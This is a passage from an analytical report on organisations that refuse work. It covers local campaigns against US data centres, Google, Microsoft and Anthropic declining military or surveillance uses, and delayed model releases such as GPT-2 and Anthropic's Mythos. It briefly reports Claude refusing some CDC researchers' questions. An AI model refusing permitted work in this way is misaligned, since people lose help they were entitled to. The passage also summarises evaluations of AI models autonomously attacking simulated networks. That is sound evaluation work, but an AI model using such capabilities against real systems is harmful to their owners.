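Many people in the area wanted these projects. Construction workers filled rows of seats at Marana's hearing, and one union member said he wanted members to have work within a half-hour drive. Beale promised 4,200 construction jobs and 400 permanent ones, and said it would pay its own energy costs without raising other customers' rates. The mayor, Jon Post, said, "Marana cannot be the community that ignores opportunities." The council approved the rezoning unanimously, though one member, whose family owned part of the land, did not vote. Raymond Brown, who lives near Project Blue, told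 KGUN 9 that the country needed such facilities and that this one would bring jobs.

### Amazon drops a campus in Loudoun County

Loudoun County, Virginia, has about 233 data-centre buildings, and their property taxes cover roughly 39 percent of its budget. In 2026 Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus there, about four times its assessed value. In late July Amazon filed plans for four data-centre buildings totalling more than 800,000 square feet. Residents objected, and one county supervisor promised to fight the plan "every step of the way".

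In October Amazon gave up its plan to build data centres on the site. Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which draws on Washington Post reporting, says Amazon will turn most of the 122 acres over to housing and mixed uses and never build data centres on them. It will also give the county 25 acres, worth about $65 million, and $5 million for housing, and it will not sue. Amazon said it had read the site's legal potential differently from the county but preferred a "shared vision" to costly litigation. The county's legal position was uncertain too, because the existing zoning gave Amazon some reason to expect approval, so the outcome was as much a negotiated settlement as a prohibition.

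The promise covers every future use of that land, so the campus's neighbours will not have servers there. The reported terms do not specify where Amazon will put the computing capacity instead. Amazon says it has invested more than $63 billion in the county since 2011, so losing one campus is unlikely to leave it without alternatives.

A day after the deal, President Trump urged developers to pay communities a "dividend" to win their support. The economist Todd Buchholz argued in the Washington Post that communities should welcome the investment but insist that developers pay for power, water and grid upgrades. In July, a House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill to make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. If such rules work, a town could accept a data centre without facing higher bills, but residents would still have to live with the noise.

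Outside money may well help some campaigns against data centres, but the November votes make it a poor explanation for the whole movement. In an August poll by Heatmap Pro and Embold Research, 75 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, whereas opinion had been roughly evenly split a year earlier. Some in the industry doubt that the opposition is local. According to Jefferson Public Radio, energy-sector commentators accuse national environmental funders of paying for groups that appear spontaneous, and a developer in Utah claimed that opponents had been bused in.

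### How many projects stop

The best-known counts of blocked or delayed data centres come from businesses that sell information about the risk of opposition. Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs, tracks local campaigns across the United States and describes its work as nonpartisan. It charges for its project-level data, so outsiders can't easily check its totals. It also counts a project delayed by a few months the same as one that was blocked.

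Heatmap Pro, the market-intelligence arm of a climate news site, counts only cancellations that follow sustained local opposition, which it finds by surveying public officials, regulatory filings and local media. Its dollar totals are probably too low because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that a third firm, Relae, counted 16 projects stopped in the third quarter of 2026. Local governments formally denied seven and blocked four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

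The table adds figures from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) and Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). The 2025 total in the first row comes from Miquel Vila, a political-risk analyst whom Fortune cites.

| Period | Outcome counted | Projects | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
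| 2025 | Blocked or stalled | 48 | $156 billion | Fortune |
| 2025 | Cancelled | 25 | 4.7 gigawatts | Gizmodo |
| January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | TechSpot |
| July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion | McLaren |
| July–September 2026 | Cancelled | not given | $130 billion | Heatmap News |
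| 2026 to early October | Cancelled | not given | $260 billion | Heatmap News |

Heatmap's dollar figure is twice Relae's for the same three months. The groups counting stoppages agree that they have grown a great deal since 2025, but the dollar totals are rough.

Cancellations are large relative to planned construction. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts 3,146 American projects due to start between 2026 and 2030, worth about $3 trillion. Heatmap's $260 billion in cancellations is about 9 percent of that, but it covers only nine months, while the plans cover five years. At the third quarter's pace, cancellations would total $520 billion a year, compared with an average of $600 billion a year in planned starts.

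That second comparison probably overstates the damage, because developers keep adding proposals and many would have failed anyway. Goldman Sachs expects about 60 percent of the capacity planned for 2027 to open on time, and about half of the capacity planned for 2028, according to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*. Shortages of workers, gas turbines and grid connections cause part of the shortfall, and they might have stopped some of the refused projects too.

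### The Texas pause

Texas shows how much of the planned capacity may be speculative. By August 2026, more than 1,800 projects, most of them data centres, had pending requests to connect to the grid run by ERCOT, the operator for most of the state. The requests totalled 474 gigawatts. The highest hourly demand ever recorded in Texas was 91 gigawatts, according to Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*.

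On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility commission to audit every data centre in the queue and to approve no more connections until they had finished. Applicants must disclose their financing, ownership, power and water use, and their plans to limit noise and traffic. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reported that ERCOT had postponed "Batch Zero", a study of how much power it could allocate to a first group of large applicants. The commission had already sent questions about water and power to 377 companies, and 28 replied, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*.

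The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) explains that the order may not cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, including El Paso, or sites that generate all their own power and never connect to the grid. A developer in a hurry could therefore avoid the pause by building a power plant next to its servers. That would avoid straining the grid for other customers, but it could expose neighbours to more noise and fumes than a grid connection would.

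The state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, called the order "all hat and no cattle". Cobler (2026), in *Data center audit lacks specifics*, reported that industry leaders welcomed the order, while policy watchers doubted that such a vague audit would curb growth. Established developers may like an audit because it could remove speculative applicants ahead of them in the queue.

Abbott set no end date, and in early October Heatmap News still described Texas projects as stalled. In November Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to pause or rein in data centres, according to The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun*. The next governor of Texas will have little political reason to speed up the audit.

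### Whether the capacity moves elsewhere

Nobody appears to have measured what share of refused data centre capacity developers rebuild elsewhere, or how long it takes them. The available evidence is indirect and mixed.

Companies still leased a record 13.5 gigawatts of capacity in North America in the third quarter of 2026, the same quarter in which Heatmap counted $130 billion of cancellations. InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026) takes the figure from the analysts datacenterHawk, who also rank Austin, Dallas–Fort Worth and West Texas among the world's four busiest markets, despite the pause. But a lease can cover a building that does not exist yet. Only 1.8 percent of rentable capacity worldwide was vacant, down from 3.5 percent a year earlier, so a company that loses a site has little existing capacity to rent instead.

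Many refusals together reduce the number of data centres built only if willing towns become scarcer than the other things developers need, such as turbines. Suppose manufacturers can supply turbines for ten large sites a year, 15 towns would accept a site, and developers choose ten of them. If three of those ten then refuse, developers can replace all three and still build ten. If eight refuse, only five other towns are available to replace them, so developers build seven that year.

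Turbines, workers and grid connections were all short in 2026, which supports the view that refusals mostly move construction around. Willing towns are becoming scarcer too. More than 300 cities, towns and counties have imposed bans or moratoria, and according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), some governments now restrict data centres before anyone proposes one. That leaves refused projects with fewer alternative sites. The National Law Review reports early signs that approved sites are gaining value and that existing buildings may command higher rents. Rents would be expected to rise if refusals are limiting supply, but higher rents also make it more profitable to build elsewhere.

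Leasing in Europe hints at relocation on a larger scale. The Nordic countries took 49 percent of European leasing in the first nine months of 2026, while the older hubs of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin took 23 percent. Ireland had restricted new data centres because of their demand for electricity. But the leasing figures do not distinguish between companies that a government had turned away and companies that preferred the Nordic countries.

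To measure relocation, researchers would need to follow individual projects. For each refusal they would record the developer, the intended tenant, the planned megawatts and the opening date, then look for later applications and leases by the same companies. They would also need to track similar projects that met no opposition, to see how many fail or are delayed anyway. Duplicate applications make the counting harder. If a developer has applied in four counties for a single campus, it can still build in the fourth after three refusals, yet a tally may show three cancelled projects. The Texas audit requires applicants to disclose their owners and controlling interests. If the state published these disclosures, researchers could at least see which companies were in the queue more than once.

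## Companies that refuse military and surveillance work

A company that turns down a military contract cannot stop its competitors from taking it, and armed forces rarely depend on one supplier. Such refusals are abstentions, like the face-recognition withdrawals of June 2020, except that the customer is richer and can retaliate. The customers had other suppliers to turn to when Google left an American drone-video programme in 2018, when Microsoft cut off part of an Israeli intelligence unit's cloud service in 2025, and when Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in 2026.

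### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Analysts were watching the footage by eye, and software that picked out vehicles, buildings and people could save them much of the time this took. Google joined as a subcontractor without announcing it and supplied tools based on TensorFlow, its machine-learning library. Gizmodo revealed Google's involvement in March 2018.

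By early April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and publish a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Within a week Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. The principles still allowed other military work, so they fell short of the policy the employees had requested.

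The contract was small. Google told staff it was worth about $9 million, while internal emails that reporters obtained put it at $15 million, with hopes that it would grow to $250 million a year. The principles may have cost Google more than giving up this contract did. In October 2018, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

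Maven continued without Google, which had been a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a company that could hire other firms. Forbes reported in 2021 that Amazon and Microsoft had taken on about $50 million of Maven work after Google left. Anduril, a defence start-up, was working on the programme by early 2019, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, by the end of that year. Palantir's Maven Smart System now puts drone feeds, satellite images and other intelligence on one map and helps officers choose targets. An American official said in February 2024 that Maven's algorithms had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The Army gave Palantir a $480 million contract that May, and a year later the Pentagon raised its ceiling to about $1.3 billion. NATO bought a version of the system in 2025.

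Google gave nine months' notice and kept working until the contract ended. No public account describes an interruption, so the Pentagon probably went without these tools for a few months at most. Google's engineers might have made the software better or delivered it sooner, but nobody has measured that. The companies that replaced Google had weaker limits on military work. Anduril makes weapons, and Palantir has never promised to avoid them. Google's larger rivals did not follow its example either. In October 2018, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Brad Smith of Microsoft each said publicly that their companies would keep supplying the American military.

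Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledges from its principles in February 2025, a little under seven years after making them. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. While the pledges were in place, Maven had grown from a pilot into a standard targeting system. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed AI contracts with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, according to AFN's *Минобороны США выделило $200 млн американским ИИ-стартапам*. In December Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new platform for its staff.

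### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals-intelligence service. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the unit kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate section of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Most of the data was stored in the Netherlands. Intelligence sources told the reporters that officers had used the archive to help identify bombing targets in Gaza.

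Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025 it published a review that found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people, although the company admitted it could not see what customers did on their own servers. Employees had been protesting for more than a year, and some had lost their jobs over it. After the Guardian's report, Microsoft opened a second review, which examined its own business records but not the customer's files. On 25 September Smith told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the story, and that Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It kept its other Israeli contracts, including cybersecurity work.

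By then, according to the Guardian, the unit had moved its archive of as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Dutch data centre, within days of the August story. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military confirmed this. If the report is right, the unit had about seven weeks' warning from the story and lost access to its recordings for days at most. The effect of losing the AI services is harder to judge, because engineers would have had to rebuild whatever depended on them.

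The new host may also find it harder to refuse. In 2021 Israel signed a $1.2 billion cloud contract, Project Nimbus, with Google and Amazon. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that Israeli officials had expected pressure from the companies' employees and shareholders, and that the contract bars both companies from cutting off Israeli agencies, even for uses that break their ordinary terms of service. Google has said that its usual policies apply to Nimbus customers. The full contract is not public. If the Guardian described it accurately, Microsoft's withdrawal pushed the data from a supplier that could enforce a ban on mass surveillance towards one whose contract prevents it from doing so.

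### What Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of the Anthropic case in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a dedicated version, Claude Gov. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers, permitting uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding.

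In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably, and that AI enabled a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract.

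Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Lin's order, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats imply different views of how replaceable Claude was, because a buyer with plenty of equivalent vendors has little reason to force one to sell.

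Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the access requested. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### What the government did in return

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with Anthropic, even business unconnected with defence. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that governments had previously reserved this label for foreign adversaries.

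Anthropic had refused two uses, but the government stopped buying Claude for everything else as well. The Treasury, the State Department, the health department and the Department of Veterans Affairs all stopped using Claude within days. One of Anthropic's partners, which had been paying it millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Most of the work that rivals gained in those weeks was therefore work Anthropic had been willing to do.

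The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either of the two refused purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the refusal did not prevent any current surveillance or weapon, and the argument was over what the department could do later without asking.

In November 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description is much broader than the two prohibitions in the court record.

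### The rivals' terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's announcements, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Axios had reported a few days earlier that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work. Google was already on GenAI.mil, and Hegseth's January order would put the same clause in any new contract Google signed.

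OpenAI's terms kept part of what Anthropic had wanted. OpenAI says its contract allows "all lawful purposes" but names domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons as limits. The published wording on autonomous weapons forbids OpenAI's system to direct them independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than Anthropic's ban because Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not prohibit autonomous weapons outright. OpenAI also says the contract holds the department to the rules in force at signing, even if officials later relax them.

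Critics attacked the surveillance clause as too loose, and within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an amendment that rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys from brokers. This is close to what Anthropic had demanded. Altman conceded that the original deal had looked opportunistic.

In a memo to his staff that leaked to the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and its public statements lies. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more protection than Anthropic's because its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared engineers involved. The claim has some merit. Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual, and Lin records that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude. A strict rule that the supplier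 can't monitor may restrain a customer less than a looser one with engineers present. Outsiders cannot judge OpenAI's claim without the full contract and some record of how the Pentagon behaves under it.

### How long the Pentagon went without

Ordinary military tasks continued without a sudden gap in AI service. Hegseth required Anthropic to continue its service for up to six months, and the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited by Freedom Bunker. Three competitors already had Pentagon contracts. By 20 November, according to Michael, the department no longer used Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain.

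Contractors had a harder time. Many had built Claude into products they sold to the government, and their trade associations told the court that members were having to re-engineer those products. This probably disrupted some programmes for months, though the associations had joined the case on Anthropic's side and did not quantify the disruption.

The Pentagon could replace Claude for drafting and analysis, but it still wanted Anthropic's Mythos, a model whose capabilities nobody else had matched. Anthropic announced Mythos, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, in April 2026. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it that month. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment".

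The table gives rough estimates for the three cases.

| Refusal | Time without the service | Substitute | Limits on the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | None reported; a few months at most | Palantir, Anduril, Amazon and Microsoft | Weaker |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Days for storage; unknown for AI services | Reportedly Amazon | Probably weaker |
| Anthropic, 2026 | None for most uses; perhaps months for contractors' products | OpenAI, Google and xAI | OpenAI's similar on surveillance, weaker on weapons |

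### Who should decide lawful military use

The government's argument starts from accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws, and officers answer to civilians whom voters can remove, while Amodei answers to his board and shareholders. On this view, if a use of force or surveillance is legal, the people entitled to forbid it have chosen not to, and a vendor that forbids it anyway makes a decision that is theirs. After a procedural win in April, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that control of military operations belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

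There is also the practical argument that a commander cannot stop during an operation to check each supplier's rules. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. Writing for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of a product that is essential to a mission.

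Amodei accepted much of the government's argument. He wrote that the department makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But his two prohibitions had different justifications, and one answers the government better than the other. The prohibition on weapons was largely about reliability. A manufacturer can state an aircraft's maximum load without taking command of the aircraft, and Anthropic knew from its own tests how Claude failed. But the Pentagon also tests every model before deploying it, and might reasonably prefer its own judgment.

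The prohibition on surveillance rested on the claim that the law was written before AI made new kinds of surveillance possible. An agency can now buy location records, browsing histories and other personal data, and use a model to combine them into a profile of almost anyone. Congress did not consider and approve this when it wrote the rules, because people then had to read files themselves. "Lawful" may therefore mean only that legislators have not yet addressed the practice. This is a fair reply to the claim that elected officials have already decided, but it doesn't show that a private company should decide in the meantime, and it would be a stronger argument for Congress to act.

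The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. Thayer concedes that a company may decline the government's business. Lin held that the Pentagon is free to choose another vendor, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. They dispute whether a company may sell to the military with conditions, and what the government may do to a company that insists on them.

### Two courts, two answers

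Anthropic sued in California and in Washington because the two designations rested on separate laws. On 27 August Lin ruled for the company on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the risk assessment was wrong about the technology. Michael's four-page memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company cannot access Claude once it is running on the Pentagon's systems.

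On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate or disrupt a system, while the law in Lin's case refers to an "adversary". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found that the way Anthropic trains Claude could itself constrain the Pentagon's operations. It also found that the exclusion resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

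The majority relied partly on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and, according to the government, Anthropic had objected to the use of Claude in a planned operation. Lin had given little weight to what appear to be the same two incidents. The researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The objection was a remark by an unnamed executive to another contractor, and Amodei had since told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. These are weak grounds for calling a supplier dangerous. The appeals judges, however, asked only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, and resolved doubts in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

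The Washington ruling left the Pentagon's exclusion in force, while Lin's injunction still blocked the wider measures. MeriTalk had described much the same division in April, after the first round of rulings, when Pentagon contracts were barred but work with other agencies could continue. According to Mondaq, defence contractors do not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

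On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic was still shut out of Pentagon work.

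### Effects beyond the lost contract

Even when other companies fully replace the one that refuses, its refusal can still change the terms they agree to. OpenAI's amended surveillance clause is the clearest possible example. The amendment and the public criticism that preceded it are documented, but the claim that Anthropic's refusal caused the amendment is an inference. It is a reasonable one, since few people would have read OpenAI's contract so closely without the refusal. Altman also said that he had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. By then, the department had spent months insisting on a clause with no exceptions.

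Google's refusal certainly changed the company, which wrote principles, cited them when it left a much larger competition, and kept its weapons pledge until 2025. The refusal's effect on the Pentagon is less certain. In February 2020 the department adopted ethical principles for AI, which an advisory board had begun to draft in the year of the Maven protests. The department had its own reasons to want reliable systems, though people sympathetic to the protesters sometimes give the protesters credit for the principles. Any influence the protesters had there may not have lasted, since the section on responsible AI in Hegseth's January 2026 memo included the line "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism."

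The documented change at Microsoft is that it applied its existing rule against mass surveillance to a military customer. Employees at other companies can now cite this decision. Neither Amazon nor Google is known to have adopted a similar policy towards Israel.

Anthropic's refusal changed the law, partly in ways that disadvantage the next company that refuses. Lin's ruling protects a supplier that criticises the government during a negotiation. The appeals court's reading lets the Pentagon exclude a domestic supplier that has no hostile intent, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could use this reading against other companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A competitor thinking of adding a condition to its contract now has to consider that it could lose all its Pentagon work, including sales through other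 contractors.

A group of employees from Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company in Washington, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They signed as individuals, and their employers continued to supply the Pentagon.

Some of the figures for Anthropic's losses are its own estimates. It told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and it still says it has lost billions in business. No court has awarded it damages. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, the most any listing had raised. Investors evidently thought it could prosper without the Pentagon. A smaller supplier that depended on defence contracts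 could not count on similar support from investors.

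## Finished models held back from release

The Pentagon could find other suppliers for most of what Claude did, but in April 2026 it could not get an equivalent of Mythos elsewhere. A developer with a model that nobody else has built can delay the world's access to it by not releasing it. Outsiders can measure that delay from the day the developer had the model to the day somebody else offered one about as good.

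### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in four sizes but published only the smallest. The largest had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the second size in May, the third in August and the full model in November. During those nine months, four research partners studied how to detect the model's writing, how readers respond to it and how extremists might use it.

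In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the full model. Neither had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from other researchers, and collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Training took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues report that their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried. OpenAI's refusal therefore kept a model of this quality from the public for about six months. For the last two or three months of the staged release, anyone could already download a similar model.

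The Brown students might never have built their copy of GPT-2 if OpenAI had released the original. They wanted to give other people a model to build on and to show how easy it was to make one. They also argued that release would help defenders, because the best tools for spotting machine-written text were themselves language models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated GPT-2 independently and planned to publish it, but OpenAI's caution and conversations with other researchers changed his mind. His decision did not keep the model from the public, because the Brown students released their copy.

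OpenAI had made copying fairly easy by publishing its method and a small working version. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy could no longer work, since motivated people could reproduce the results.

OpenAI had also looked for misuse and found some talk of it on public forums. It attributed this to the press coverage, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Those discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI could not see what skilled criminals or intelligence services were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model. But in November it still reported no significant move towards misuse, even though the Brown version had been public since August. The delay therefore probably didn't prevent much harm.

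In *Claude Mythos*, the newsletter writer Zvi calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thinks the worry about it was reasonable at the time. Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 report and later co-founded Anthropic, has become warier of using "imagined future risks" to justify present policy (quoted in Willison, 2024).

### When Mythos was ready and who got it

Anthropic's reason for holding back Claude Mythos Preview was more specific than OpenAI's fears about fake news. The model could find flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them, mostly without human help. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said the company did not plan to release this version to the public. It would instead give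 the model to organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair the flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

A leak shortly before the announcement had already revealed the model's existence to the public, according to Zvi in *AI #162*. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Anthropic had had models of this class since February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The table compares these dates with those of the competing models discussed below.

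| 2026 | Event | Months after February |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic first has Mythos-class models | 0 |
| March, roughly | First partners begin using Mythos Preview | 1 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces it, with 11 named partners and over 40 other organisations | 2 |
| April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does about as well on one simulated attack | 2 |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations | 4 |
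| June | Mythos-class models become generally available, with safeguards | 4 |
| August | Zhipu releases GLM-5.3, which anyone can download | 6 |

In October Amodei defended the four-month wait in a reply on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He listed it among nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote.

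That is his own estimate, and people disagreed about the size of the lead. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, reports that the writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's index and found Mythos only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the comparison meant much. A general index can also fail to show a large lead in one skill, such as breaking into computers. But if Anthropic's overall lead was about the seven weeks a model typically spends at the top of that index, it would have ended well before a four-month wait was over.

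By holding back Mythos, Anthropic mainly gave up sales and customers. Its own staff could still use the model, and the partners were to pay for it after their free credits, worth up to $100 million, ran out. Holding back Mythos also didn't require Anthropic to stop developing models. It went on releasing others, including Claude Opus 4.7 in April, and in February of that year it had withdrawn its promise to pause development without adequate safeguards.

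### How soon others caught up

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to a company's network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

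In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the test in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. On this test, OpenAI had matched the original Mythos Preview about two months after Anthropic first had models of that class.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. A model that succeeded 45 percent of the time would finish three times or fewer in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests, and six times or more in another quarter. The newer Mythos also finished a second simulation that no model had finished before, so Anthropic may have kept some of its lead. Neither simulated network had defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own, but would not say whether it could break into well-defended ones.

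A closed model from a rival is less dangerous than one that anybody can download, because the rival can watch for misuse and cut off those responsible. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, compared open-weight models with closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Zhipu, performed about as well on tests of separate hacking skills as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. In longer simulated attacks it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare.

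A lag of four to seven months from the Mythos announcement would put a downloadable equivalent between August and November. AISI warned against this kind of extrapolation because open models might not repeat the jump that Mythos had made. The first candidate was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found it well below the newest frontier models.

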